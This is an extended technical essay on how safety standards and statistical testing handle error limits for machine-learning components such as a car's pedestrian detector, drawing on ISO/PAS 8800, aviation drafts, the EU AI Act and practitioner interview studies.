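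ISO/PAS 8800 treats such errors as "output insufficiencies" of AI elements, which it distinguishes from systematic errors and random hardware errors. A missed pedestrian can therefore count as an output insufficiency even if no one finds a bug or a broken part. The document also provides a causal model for tracing insufficiencies to their sources, which a development team uses to derive safety requirements and ways of reducing risk. For example, a team might trace a collision with a wheelchair user to the detector's low scores for wheelchairs, and those scores to a training set with very few examples of wheelchairs. The resulting safety requirement would apply to the training data. One part of the document covers refining safety requirements to manage uncertainty, and another covers analysing the safety of the data set.

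TR 5469 is most useful for its list of causes of uncertainty, including vague specifications, changing environments and limited test coverage. Its introduction warns that adding examples of familiar cases can make a model worse at handling rarer but real ones. For instance, if a carmaker keeps adding images from its busiest cities to the training data, its detector could get worse on country roads.

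The report sorts AI technologies into three classes. Class I covers those that existing functional safety standards can handle. For Class II, developers can identify other methods that give the required properties. For Class III, nobody has yet identified such methods. A neural pedestrian detector is probably Class II at best, so its developers would have to assemble a set of methods and defend it.

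EASA explains its thinking most clearly in its March 2024 concept paper, which it wrote to prepare for formal rules. The paper lists "dealing with the particular sources of uncertainties" among the main challenges of ML, alongside biased data and unintended behaviour. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, and can then compare the data with those conditions.

The draft ED-324 first defines an "ML constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. The team assures the constituent as a single unit, and everything outside it stays under the existing aviation standards. For the braking detector, the constituent would include the code that resizes camera images before the network receives them, since a change to that code could alter the error rate as much as a change to the weights.

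### Measuring it

About three of the 172 pages in ISO/PAS 8800 concern refined requirements for managing uncertainty, and about one concerns metrics, measurements and thresholds. An annex of about five pages covers typical performance metrics for ML. Page counts are a crude guide to substance. But even with a good list of metrics, the team must decide what to count, and that choice can hide most of the risk.

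In an invented example, a team tests two detectors on recordings of 1,000 pedestrians, each visible in 60 images. Both miss 1,200 of the 60,000 appearances, so both have a detection rate of 98% per image. The first detector's misses are scattered, about one per person, and hardly affect braking. The second detector finds 980 people in every image and never finds the other 20. A team that reports results per image would rate the two as equal, but a car with the second detector would fail to brake for one pedestrian in 50.

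EASA's concept paper describes procedure in more detail. Its "learning assurance" process turns the V model into a W. The team writes requirements for the ML component and its data, then collects the data, labels them and checks them against those requirements. It trains the model and verifies it on data kept out of training. The second half of the W covers the version that will run on board. Engineers often compress a network to fit a small computer, which can change its outputs. They therefore verify the installed version as well, then check the whole component against the original requirements.

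A carmaker could use this sequence for the pedestrian detector almost unchanged. It would prevent some basic mistakes, such as testing the detector on a workstation and then installing a compressed version with a higher error rate.

In the concept paper, EASA also expects applicants to give quantified bounds on generalisation, meaning how much worse the model might perform on new data than on the development data. This is more specific than a general duty to consider uncertainty. But EASA left some of the methods to later research, in particular a project called Machine Learning Application Approval, which studied generalisation, robustness and whether data are complete and representative. The concept paper offers objectives and does not "constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance."

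The questions that EASA suggested to other authorities in September 2026 are similarly open. An authority might ask how an applicant selected and labelled its data, and whether the tests cover abnormal and borderline conditions as well as normal ones. An assessor could usefully ask a carmaker the same questions, but couldn't tell from them how many night-time recordings would be enough, or how to compare answers from two applicants who divided up the conditions differently.

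### Deriving a limit

ISO 21448 comes closest to showing how a team could derive a limit. The team must define acceptance criteria for the risk, and it can take them from an established principle, for instance that a new system should be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. An annex then works back from harm to the vehicle's behaviour:

$$A_H = R_{HB} \times P_{E|HB} \times P_{C|E} \times P_{S|C}$$

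Here $A_H$ is the acceptable rate of harm and $R_{HB}$ is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are the chances that the behaviour happens where it could cause harm, that the people involved then fail to avoid an accident, and that the accident is severe enough to count.

Suppose the carmaker accepts one injury from unwanted hard braking per 100 million hours of driving. Another vehicle is close behind in 5% of these events, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases, and 20% of the resulting collisions injure someone. The three probabilities multiply to 0.001, so the car may brake hard without cause at most once per 100,000 hours. If vehicles follow closely in 10% of cases instead of 5%, the permitted rate halves. All these numbers are invented, and a real team would need evidence for each.

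This limit applies to the car, and the detector needs its own. At 30 images a second, 100,000 hours is about 11 billion images. The detector can be allowed to produce far more than one false detection per 11 billion images, because the braking software can wait until an object is detected in several images or check the radar before braking. The acceptable rate depends on how often false detections persist from one image to the next, and on whether the radar makes mistakes in the same places. ISO 21448 doesn't give a general method for deriving the detector's limit from the car's, and a team that changes its braking software would have to redo the calculation even if the detector stayed the same.

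ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI side and leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. The team therefore receives a limit for the car and has to translate it into thresholds for the model, again without a specific method.

An output insufficiency fits neither the hardware failure rates nor the lists of software methods in ISO 26262, and CARIAD complains that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't define how an AI system can reach an ASIL. If the hazard analysis moves a requirement from ASIL B to ASIL C, the team therefore has no agreed way to work out how much lower the detector's error rate should be.

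The first issue of the draft aviation standard covers functions only up to development assurance level C, the level for failures with "major" consequences, or the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. An applicant can't use it for a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, because the hazard assessment would give that function a higher level. SAE International and EUROCAE present this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit is crude, but an assessor can apply it without knowing the model's error rate.

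According to the same presentation, a deployed model is software, so it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but safety in ML is also "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance." These statements are compatible if the requirement includes the permitted error rate. For example, a model that misses one object in a thousand is correct if the requirement allows two.

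This would resolve the conflict over failed tests that Salay and Czarnecki found in ISO 26262, but it also makes safety depend much more on the requirement. If engineers set the permitted rate too high, the model can be correct and qualified and still be unsafe. The committee expects system-level requirements to guide the model's performance, so the whole assessment depends on how well engineers derive that rate.

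### When the detector exceeds the limit

If a function does not meet its acceptance criteria, ISO 21448 has the team revise the design and evaluate the function again. The team can improve a sensor or algorithm, restrict the conditions in which the function works, or hand control to the driver. A carmaker whose detector does badly at night might add an infrared camera or lower the top speed at which it claims the system can prevent a collision after dark.

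ISO/PAS 8800 follows the same cycle during development and extends it to cars on the road. The manufacturer collects field data, evaluates the risk and chooses countermeasures, which may include retraining. A retrained model goes through validation and approval again before it reaches customers. The manufacturer also periodically checks whether the reasons in its assurance argument for believing the car is safe still hold.

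The manufacturer still has to decide what result would trigger action. Suppose a fleet reports 30 late brakings in its first winter. Whether that exceeds the limit depends on how many hours the fleet drove and how many late brakings the cars failed to record. If nobody settled these matters before launch, the people who would have to pay for a recall will also judge the reports.

Some responses should be built into the architecture, so that the vehicle reacts before anyone has analysed a report. TR 5469 describes a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits, as well as switching to a backup and using several different models. EASA's concept paper includes mitigation for the risk that remains when an applicant can't fully open the "black box". These measures help only if the monitor can detect the problem. A supervisor that checks whether the car is braking too hard can catch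 a false detection, but it can't catch a missed pedestrian if none of the sensors registered the person.

Under the draft ED-324, a model that falls short doesn't qualify, although applicants may qualify a correct model with "open problem reports" (records of known defects). The draft also excludes models that keep learning in service. This makes the evidence easier to interpret, because the aircraft flies with the model that engineers tested. TR 5469 cautions that continuous improvement gradually moves a function away from the behaviour that engineers have verified.

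Medical regulators have dealt with updates in more detail. Like the older standards, IEC 62304, the general standard for medical device software, prescribes a development process and grades it by the harm a failure could cause. For AI, the US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests for each, the acceptance criteria, and the benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer should record any change that fails its criteria and not release it. The guidance is therefore clear about what to do when a model fails, but the manufacturer still proposes the criteria. A carmaker could borrow the idea by setting the tests for a retrained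 detector, including those for cyclists and wheelchair users, before retraining it.

### Large language models

None of the published documents contains specific requirements for large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and generate text on request. Several are broad enough to include them in principle. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on ML in general and isn't restricted to particular AI methods. TR 5469 and the planned TS 22440 also cover the use of AI to design safety functions, so they would apply to a language model that drafts braking code. But a metric such as missed pedestrians per encounter has no obvious equivalent for a language model that writes a paragraph of advice to a pilot.

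The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each training example. That appears to exclude most language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text and often go through reinforcement learning afterwards. EUROCAE and SAE plan to cover reinforcement learning and other techniques in a second issue.

EASA's position is still developing. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The 2024 concept paper included language models in the agency's long-term plan but deferred them. In June, EASA (2026) released a new version for comment that adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and more advanced automation. The announcement describes the planned technical scope as complete but doesn't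 mention language models by name. In September, EASA still listed them among emerging technologies for discussion.

### The link to the EU AI Act

European law could make some of these expectations binding. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI-based safety components of products among high-risk uses. The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, data governance, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't put a figure on that level. Its requirements are therefore much like those of the standards.

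For aircraft, the requirements apply indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take the high-risk requirements into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as part of its response. The Act treats cars similarly, through the rules for approving new vehicle types. The Act therefore doesn't give a carmaker a legal error limit for the detector, and future vehicle rules might not set one either.

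The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists a 12-month delay to the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

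The amendment also removed industrial machines and their AI safety components from the Act's direct requirements, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to write replacements into the machinery regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to this gap on behalf of European trade unions. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault, because the forklift kept no suitable record.

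In the meantime manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani reply that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one. They have an interest in stricter rules, and the lawmakers' stated reason was to avoid duplication, but Ståhl and Romani are right about what a standard can do. A forklift maker would not have to use a voluntary standard's method for limiting a detector's errors, even if the method were good.

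### Should a standard prescribe the method?

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice of methods open by design. Because AI has so many applications and changes so quickly, ISO considers it "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for making the remaining risk low enough. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building each project's assurance argument.

The older standards give this position some support. The rules about pointers and variable names in ISO 26262 turned out not to fit ML, and a table of approved training methods written today could become outdated faster than those rules did. Uses also differ, so a classifier that sorts machine parts under fixed lamps doesn't need the same data or tests as a pedestrian detector, and a method strict enough for the road could waste a lot of effort in the factory. EASA makes a related argument that the evidence required should increase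 with the risk and with how heavily people rely on the system.

Teams and assessors then lack a common measure. For example, two suppliers might offer the same carmaker a pedestrian detector. One reports misses per image on sunny and rainy days combined, and the other reports misses per pedestrian in the worst weather it tested. Each gives a sensible argument for its choice, but the carmaker can't tell which detector is safer. An assessor who thinks a threshold is too generous has no agreed figure or calculation to point to.

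When standards leave methods open, different places can also end up with different rules. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) describe the US and European approaches to ML in aircraft as complementary but currently different, and recommend harmonising them or finding a practical way for them to coexist.

The US National Academies concluded in 2025 that safety-critical ML needs new standards and new methods of testing. The standards depend partly on the methods, since a committee can't sensibly require a test that nobody has developed. That is a reason to leave requirements open where the science is unsettled, for example on how to calculate a useful generalisation bound for a large network. It is a weaker reason to omit requirements that need only simple arithmetic, such as reporting misses per person as well as per image,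 or stating how many separate drives a test set came from.

Prescribing how to measure a model's results is different from prescribing how to build the model, though both sides of the argument tend to treat the two as a single question of "method". ISO 26262 limits the rate of random hardware failures without specifying particular parts, so manufacturers have been free to adopt better ones. A standard for ML could likewise leave the network and the training to developers while specifying what they count, which conditions they report separately, and how they work back from an acceptable rate of harm.

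Setting a single error limit for every detector would be a mistake. The errors that a car can tolerate depend on its speed, its other sensors and the software between the detector and the brakes, so a limit that suits a delivery robot at walking pace could be dangerous on a motorway. But a committee could standardise how the limit is derived, and the annex to ISO 21448 already does part of this for the vehicle as a whole. The standards still lack a method for deriving the detector's limit from the vehicle's, and a rule for what happens when test results are too few or too mixed to show that the detector meets its limit.

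## What engineers report in interviews

The lack of an error limit affects engineers long before anyone assesses a finished car, for instance when they decide which images to collect. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people about how they specify training data and runtime monitors, checks that run alongside a model while the product is in use. Eight of the ten worked for five companies, including a carmaker, an automated-driving firm and a telecommunications company. The other two were academics who had worked with ML in industry.

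The researchers identified 17 challenges in the transcripts and sorted them into six groups, one of which concerns unsuitable safety standards. Five interviewees said that the standards their companies use give no suitable guidance for developing ML models. The interviews were open-ended, so the other five were not necessarily satisfied with the standards. ISO/PAS 8800 had not yet come out, and the complaints are mostly about ISO 26262.

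### How much rain and how much darkness

One function developer's team had agreed to collect data "under varying weather conditions", and the developer asked, "What does that mean?" Another interviewee, who worked on automated driving, wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, how much rain and how much snow.

How much night data a team needs depends on whether the data are for training or testing. In a training set, night images may need to be much more common than night driving, because detection is harder in the dark. A test set needs enough night drives to measure the night error rate separately. An instruction to vary the weather doesn't specify either amount. A requirements engineer in the study complained that ISO 26262 doesn't cover whether data are representative.

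Six interviewees said that requirements for the variety or completeness of data were missing. Without them, some teams select data by what Heyn and colleagues call "grown habits". These habits may be good, but an assessor can't check them because nobody has properly documented them.

Labels cause similar problems. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about the instructions that annotators follow. Companies had version-controlled guidelines and drew on several standards, including ISO 26262, but one participant still called defining these requirements "mostly an ad hoc process". Guidelines could leave it unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

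Such gaps affect the measured error rate as well as the training. Suppose half the annotators label construction workers as pedestrians and half don't. If a detector finds every worker, about half of those detections will be counted as false, even though the car should brake for all of them. Tight budgets make labelling worse, and one participant estimated that correcting the resulting errors cost three times as much as labelling the data properly would have.

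### A failure rate for hardware only

A principal engineer in the study by Heyn and colleagues pointed out that ISO 26262 gives an acceptable number of hardware faults per hour and explains how to achieve it. For software, the engineer said, "it doesn't give any failure rates or anything like that". A trained detector also counts as software under the standard, so its developers can measure its error rate but have no limit to compare it with.

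For *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 practitioners at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022, and heard the same complaint. One participant said a team can't use statistical figures to define correctness under ISO 26262, because the product "should be correct always". The participant thought this was a bad way to think even about classical electronics, which also fails sometimes. Another wondered whether recognising 99% of the boxes around objects was enough, and how to balance missed objects against false detections.

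Practitioners nevertheless often faced pressure to give precise accuracy figures for their models. Of the 19 participants, 17 discussed breaking a requirement down into smaller ones. One could work out roughly how accurate a system had to be from what the function required, but not how precise the labels had to be. The label precision needed depends on how the software uses the data, so the developers have to translate the requirement again, and "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere".

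The participants had methods of their own. One described running millions of driving scenarios and analysing the results statistically. Another divided the task among several sensors and algorithms, so that all of them would be very unlikely to miss the same pedestrian and each could have a reasonable requirement. In a hypothetical example, a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person one time in 10,000. But if the radar misses half of the people the camera misses, both miss one person in 200. The team therefore needs evidence of how often the sensors miss the same people, which testing each sensor separately can't provide.

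### Confidence scores and the safety monitor

Five of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed had trouble defining metrics for a monitor. A simple monitor might alert the driver when the detector's scores fall below a threshold. One interviewee didn't know whether to use a confidence score, an accuracy score or something else. A functional safety manager agreed that confidence was important but asked, "what can actually go wrong here?"

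A confidence score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that the detector is right nine times in ten, so a team that hasn't compared scores with results can't tell how many errors a threshold of 0.6 would catch. If the detector draws no box around a pedestrian, the monitor has no score to check. Heyn and colleagues recommend relating the confidence measure to clearly defined performance metrics before using it in a monitor.

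Four interviewees could see only what went into the model and what came out. In one case the reason was commercial, because the supplier would not reveal the details. A carmaker can at least negotiate for such details. One participant in the study by Habibullah and colleagues described joint reviews in which suppliers explain their safety arguments, but had never seen a supplier of satellite positioning or maps produce a study showing that its product met an integrity level.

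Because the standards fit ML poorly, companies often assure safety through a monitor that contains no ML, which engineers can write by hand and assess under the existing standards. A function developer objected that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead", and argued that safety should come from the model and monitor together.

Other interviewees gave practical reasons for caution. Computing power in a car is limited, so the monitor has to be small and fast. The team also has to show that the model, which it may have developed under ordinary quality management, can't interfere with the monitor's memory or communications. A monitor that independently checks the model's detections also rejects some correct ones. Suppose a detector finds 990 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the monitor wrongly rejects ten of those detections. The car now fails to brake for 20 people instead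 of ten. The monitor may also prevent much unwanted braking, so whether it makes the car safer depends on which hazard matters more.

Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which could make the monitor lighter and less restrictive. But the model then needs its own safety requirements, and these may create requirements for the training data. The interviewees didn't know how to write these requirements.

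### Two experts and a lower count

An earlier study, *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018), found ISO 26262 a better fit. Of the 34 unit-level methods that Salay and colleagues had assessed, Henriksson and colleagues kept the 27 that the standard highly recommends at ASIL D. They held that most of these still apply to ML and that seven need adapting. Salay and colleagues had found about 40% of the methods inapplicable, which would be around 11 of the 27. Henriksson and colleagues sent their list to two functional safety experts for written comments, then interviewed each for under an hour.

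Much of the gap comes from what each group counted. Salay and colleagues had a separate category for methods that don't apply at all. Henriksson and colleagues reported no such category and took the seven methods from the category of those that need adapting. They also judged methods more by their purpose. For example, they considered initialising variables useful for units that include ML because it makes a software unit easier to interpret. It does this for the ordinary code around a network, but not for the trained weights. The two experts' review wasn't an independent recount, because the list they received included comments by Salay and colleagues. They mainly advised on how to adapt the seven methods.

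Branch coverage, which measures how many of a program's alternative paths the tests run, is an example of a method that applies to neural networks but is of little use. Henriksson and colleagues list it as covered by current tools, but write that full branch coverage of a neural network is irrelevant. A typical network performs the same calculations on every image, so a few images may run nearly all of its code without revealing which pedestrians it misses. They suggest measuring how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. They also want requirements to cover the training process and the network's design, and tests to include ways of detecting when a model is uncertain or outside its training domain, but they don't specify how much uncertainty is acceptable.

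### Few companies have formally adopted ISO/PAS 8800

The most direct evidence on how teams use ISO/PAS 8800 comes from *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 12 people, mostly safety engineers and researchers, and then six more who evaluated the thesis's guidance. Some participants had read ISO/PAS 8800 or heard of it, but their companies largely had no formal process for following it.

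One explanation in the thesis is that ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, and a company that complies before the revision may have to redo some of the work. Another is that the standard follows the V model, while many software teams release small updates continuously. One participant said that a team can't produce a full safety case for each of thousands of updates, and that auditors "usually understand and are reasonable" if the team shows evidence of some work. The participant also said that companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 without doing everything it requires. If this one person's account is accurate, a certificate may be weaker evidence about a detector than the text of the standard suggests.

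Because few participants had applied ISO/PAS 8800, the students often used experience with ISO 26262 as a substitute. The thesis is therefore better evidence that companies have been slow to adopt the new document than of how well it works. AutoConnectedCar's *Software Defined Vehicles AI-Designed & Safety Standards Not Met & Rusty?* (2026), a trade-press article, describes an industry survey in which interest in adopting ISO/PAS 8800 fell and fewer professionals reported having to follow ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. This also suggests slow adoption, though survey results can change because different people respond.

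In the second round, participants judged how far AI tools could automate the work. They accepted a high degree of automation for managing data, and the least for turning a goal such as "do not hit pedestrians" into measurable requirements, a step for which the standards give no specific method.

When a team does set limits, they can go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 people from automotive companies and research institutes between March and June 2025. They conclude that accuracy thresholds and acceptable uncertainty margins often lag behind the software. For example, a team might add a prediction of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds without recording how wrong that prediction may be. Margins could plausibly lag in this way, but the conclusion is partly the researchers' interpretation, because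 the interviewee quoted on this point talks about tracking and predicting objects and doesn't mention margins.

All these interview studies are small, and they are not fully independent. All but the 2018 study come from Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg, share several researchers, and rely heavily on the Swedish car industry. Heyn and colleagues also had to let company contacts suggest interviewees. Because the researchers asked about challenges, interviewees were bound to report some. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur and of what they look like in practice, but they can't establish how common the problems are, and they provide little information about aircraft or factory machinery.

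### Which complaints the newer standards answer

ISO/PAS 8800 answers some of the older complaints, at least in outline. Three people interviewed by Heyn and colleagues were unsure what conditions their systems would operate in, and so what data to collect. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements from sources that include a definition of the possible inputs. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) reports that it also addresses the quality and coverage of training and test data. The requirements engineer who found nothing in ISO 26262 about representative data would now find something, but the colleague who asked how much of the data should show darkness would still have to work out the share.

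ISO/PAS 8800 only partly answers the complaint about failure rates, because it leaves the thresholds to each team. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the document also assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's risk limit down into error rates for the AI component, and that this has not happened for "level 3" systems, in which the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver must take over on request. The practitioner who wondered about 99% of boxes would face the same question one step earlier, when deriving error rates from the vehicle's risk limit.

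*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* includes runtime monitoring in its summary of ISO/PAS 8800 but concludes that the specification doesn't fully address monitoring or models that adapt while in use. An engineer choosing a confidence threshold would still have to establish what the score means for their particular detector.

The revision of ISO/PAS 8800 has recently begun, according to Fraunhofer's *Interview with Moritz Schneider*. On 2 June 2026, the responsible committee also started a technical report, listed as TR 25016 in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. A worked example in that report could show how one team chose the number of night drives to record and why it recorded no more.

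## What statistical theory says about proving a low error rate

Before a team records any night drives, it can calculate the smallest number that could be enough to show that a detector's error rate is low. It first has to choose the error rate it wants to rule out and the risk it will accept of passing a detector whose error rate is higher.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its detector misses at most one in 100 pedestrians at night. The team records separate night drives, picks one pedestrian at random from each, and counts a failure if the detector doesn't find that person in time for the car to brake. Each drive is then an independent unit, meaning it counts as a separate statistical draw.

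Let $a$ be the limit, here 0.01, and suppose the detector's true error rate is just above it. The detector then gets a single unit right with a probability of about $1-a$, and $n$ units in a row with a probability of about $(1-a)^n$. The test misleads the team if this inadequate detector gets through without a failure. The team therefore chooses $n$ so that the probability of this is no more than some small value $d$, the error probability:

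$$(1-a)^n \le d$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-a) \le \ln d$. Since $\ln(1-a)$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln d}{\ln(1-a)}$$

With $a = 0.01$ and $d = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the team needs at least 299 drives without a miss. When $a$ is small, $\ln(1-a)$ is close to $-a$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so the team needs roughly $3/a$ drives, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of one in 1,000, the rule gives 3,000 drives, close to the exact figure of 2,995.

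*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) recommends using this bound to plan how much to record in each driving condition. Lowering the limit adds far more drives than lowering the error probability. Tightening the limit from one in 100 to one in 1,000 requires ten times as many drives, while cutting the error probability from 5% to 0.1% at the original limit raises the number only from 299 to 688.

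The 299-drive bound is a minimum because it assumes no misses. Allowing one miss raises it to 473 drives, and allowing two raises it to 628. The team has to fix the number of allowed misses in advance, because adding drives until the figures look good gives a bad detector extra chances to pass. Even a detector that misses only one pedestrian in 1,000, a tenth of the limit, would fail about a quarter of 299-drive tests by missing at least one pedestrian.

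If engineers retrain the detector after a miss, they have to start the count again, because the evidence has to come from the version the carmaker will sell. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about road testing in general.

The calculation for a rate per hour is similar. At a rate of $\lambda$ failures an hour, the probability of no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the team needs about $3/\lambda$ failure-free hours. In the invented example based on ISO 21448, the car is allowed to brake hard without cause at most once per 100,000 hours. The carmaker would need 300,000 hours without such an event, which 100 test cars could cover in 3,000 hours each. The ASIL D target for random hardware failures is one per 100 million hours. To show that a detector is equally dependable, the carmaker would need about 300 million failure-free hours, or 1,000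 cars driving day and night for 34 years.

### Why testing alone can't prove very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before they considered neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so a laboratory running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They then examined two possible shortcuts.

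Engineers might fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but reaching the flight target this way would take too long. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. Finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second, because it would so rarely cause a failure.

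Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure; after 130, it was 70 times. Testing finds the frequent faults early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less.

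The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong together. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of failure in a single hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1%. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict.

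Testing can't easily show whether versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once per 10,000 hours, and at least two of them fail together once per 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one. They could make the same mistake with the second pedestrian recogniser that Salay and colleagues recommend.

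How low an error rate testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available about it, including how much testing somebody can pay for. These results set no fixed limit, and in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini object that other authors credited them with hard limits such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Faster computers have made it practical to run huge numbers of simulated tests, but engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks the results. For a camera-based detector, they would also need evidence that it makes the same errors on simulated streets as on real ones.

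Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss opportunities to reduce risk. But he accepts that quantification won't always be practical, so he doubts that standards will make it an explicit objective. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 systems, even though it also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

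Engineers can design a system so that no single piece of software needs an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. About 30,000 failure-free demands would support a claim at that level, which is a large but feasible test. A carmaker could similarly set a failure-rate limit for its detector that it can test, and rely on radar and the braking software for the rest of the protection, provided it has evidence about how often these components fail together.

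### What counts as an independent unit

A camera that takes 30 images a second collects 299 images in about ten seconds, but these can't replace 299 drives because they show the same people in the same light. Patel and Jung therefore count recorded sequences rather than frames, unless someone has shown that the frames are independent. Under this rule, their own LiDAR dataset was too small to prove any of their target limits. Even separate recordings may not be independent if the same car made them on the same day in the same weather.

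Some statistical models allow for this dependence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao use one probability for a failure on any given execution and another for a failure immediately after a previous one. This model suits a detector whose misses come in runs. But the assessor has to judge how strong the dependence is, as well as how often failures occur.

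The units must also come from the conditions in which customers will drive, or the measured error rate may differ from the rate on the road. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that a lower target needs a more exact estimate. An unrepresentative mixture of conditions that hardly matters when the limit is one error in 20 could therefore undermine a claim of one in 10,000.

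Testing each condition separately removes part of this problem. If $\pi_c$ is the share of driving in condition $c$ and $A_c$ is the error rate there, the overall rate is

$$A = \sum_c \pi_c A_c \le \max_c A_c$$

A detector that meets the limit in every condition also meets it for any mix of those conditions, as long as the test drives within each condition resemble real ones. Patel and Jung use this relation for weather.

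Testing each combination of conditions separately requires more data. With eight combinations of day or night, dry or wet, and town or country, the team needs at least 299 drives for each, or 2,392 in total. If its safety argument relies on all eight results together, the team divides the error probability by eight under Patel and Jung's rule. This raises the minimum to 505 drives per combination, or 4,040 in total. The team would have to seek out wet country roads at night much more often than customers drive on them.

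### What the team believed before the test

The zero-failure bound limits the chance that a bad detector passes. It doesn't give the chance that a detector that passed is bad, because that also depends on how plausible it was before testing that the detector was good. Bayesian methods start with that judgement, called a prior, and update it with the test results.

With no useful prior knowledge, the update is disappointing. Littlewood and Strigini show that after $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another $t$ hours is

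$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has only an even chance of running for another 1,000.

A strong prior can reduce the amount of testing, but most assessors can't justify a probability for every possible error rate. They may be able to justify a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, an example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a belief like this. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that, of all the complete priors that fit the belief, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

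Suppose the team's limit is still $a$, one in 100, and the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the true rate is no higher than $g$, one in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the good detector exactly at $g$ and the bad one just above $a$, where it is most likely to survive the test. After $n$ units without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the detector meets the limit is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)(1-a)^n}$$

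For 95% confidence, this gives:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | Failure-free units needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
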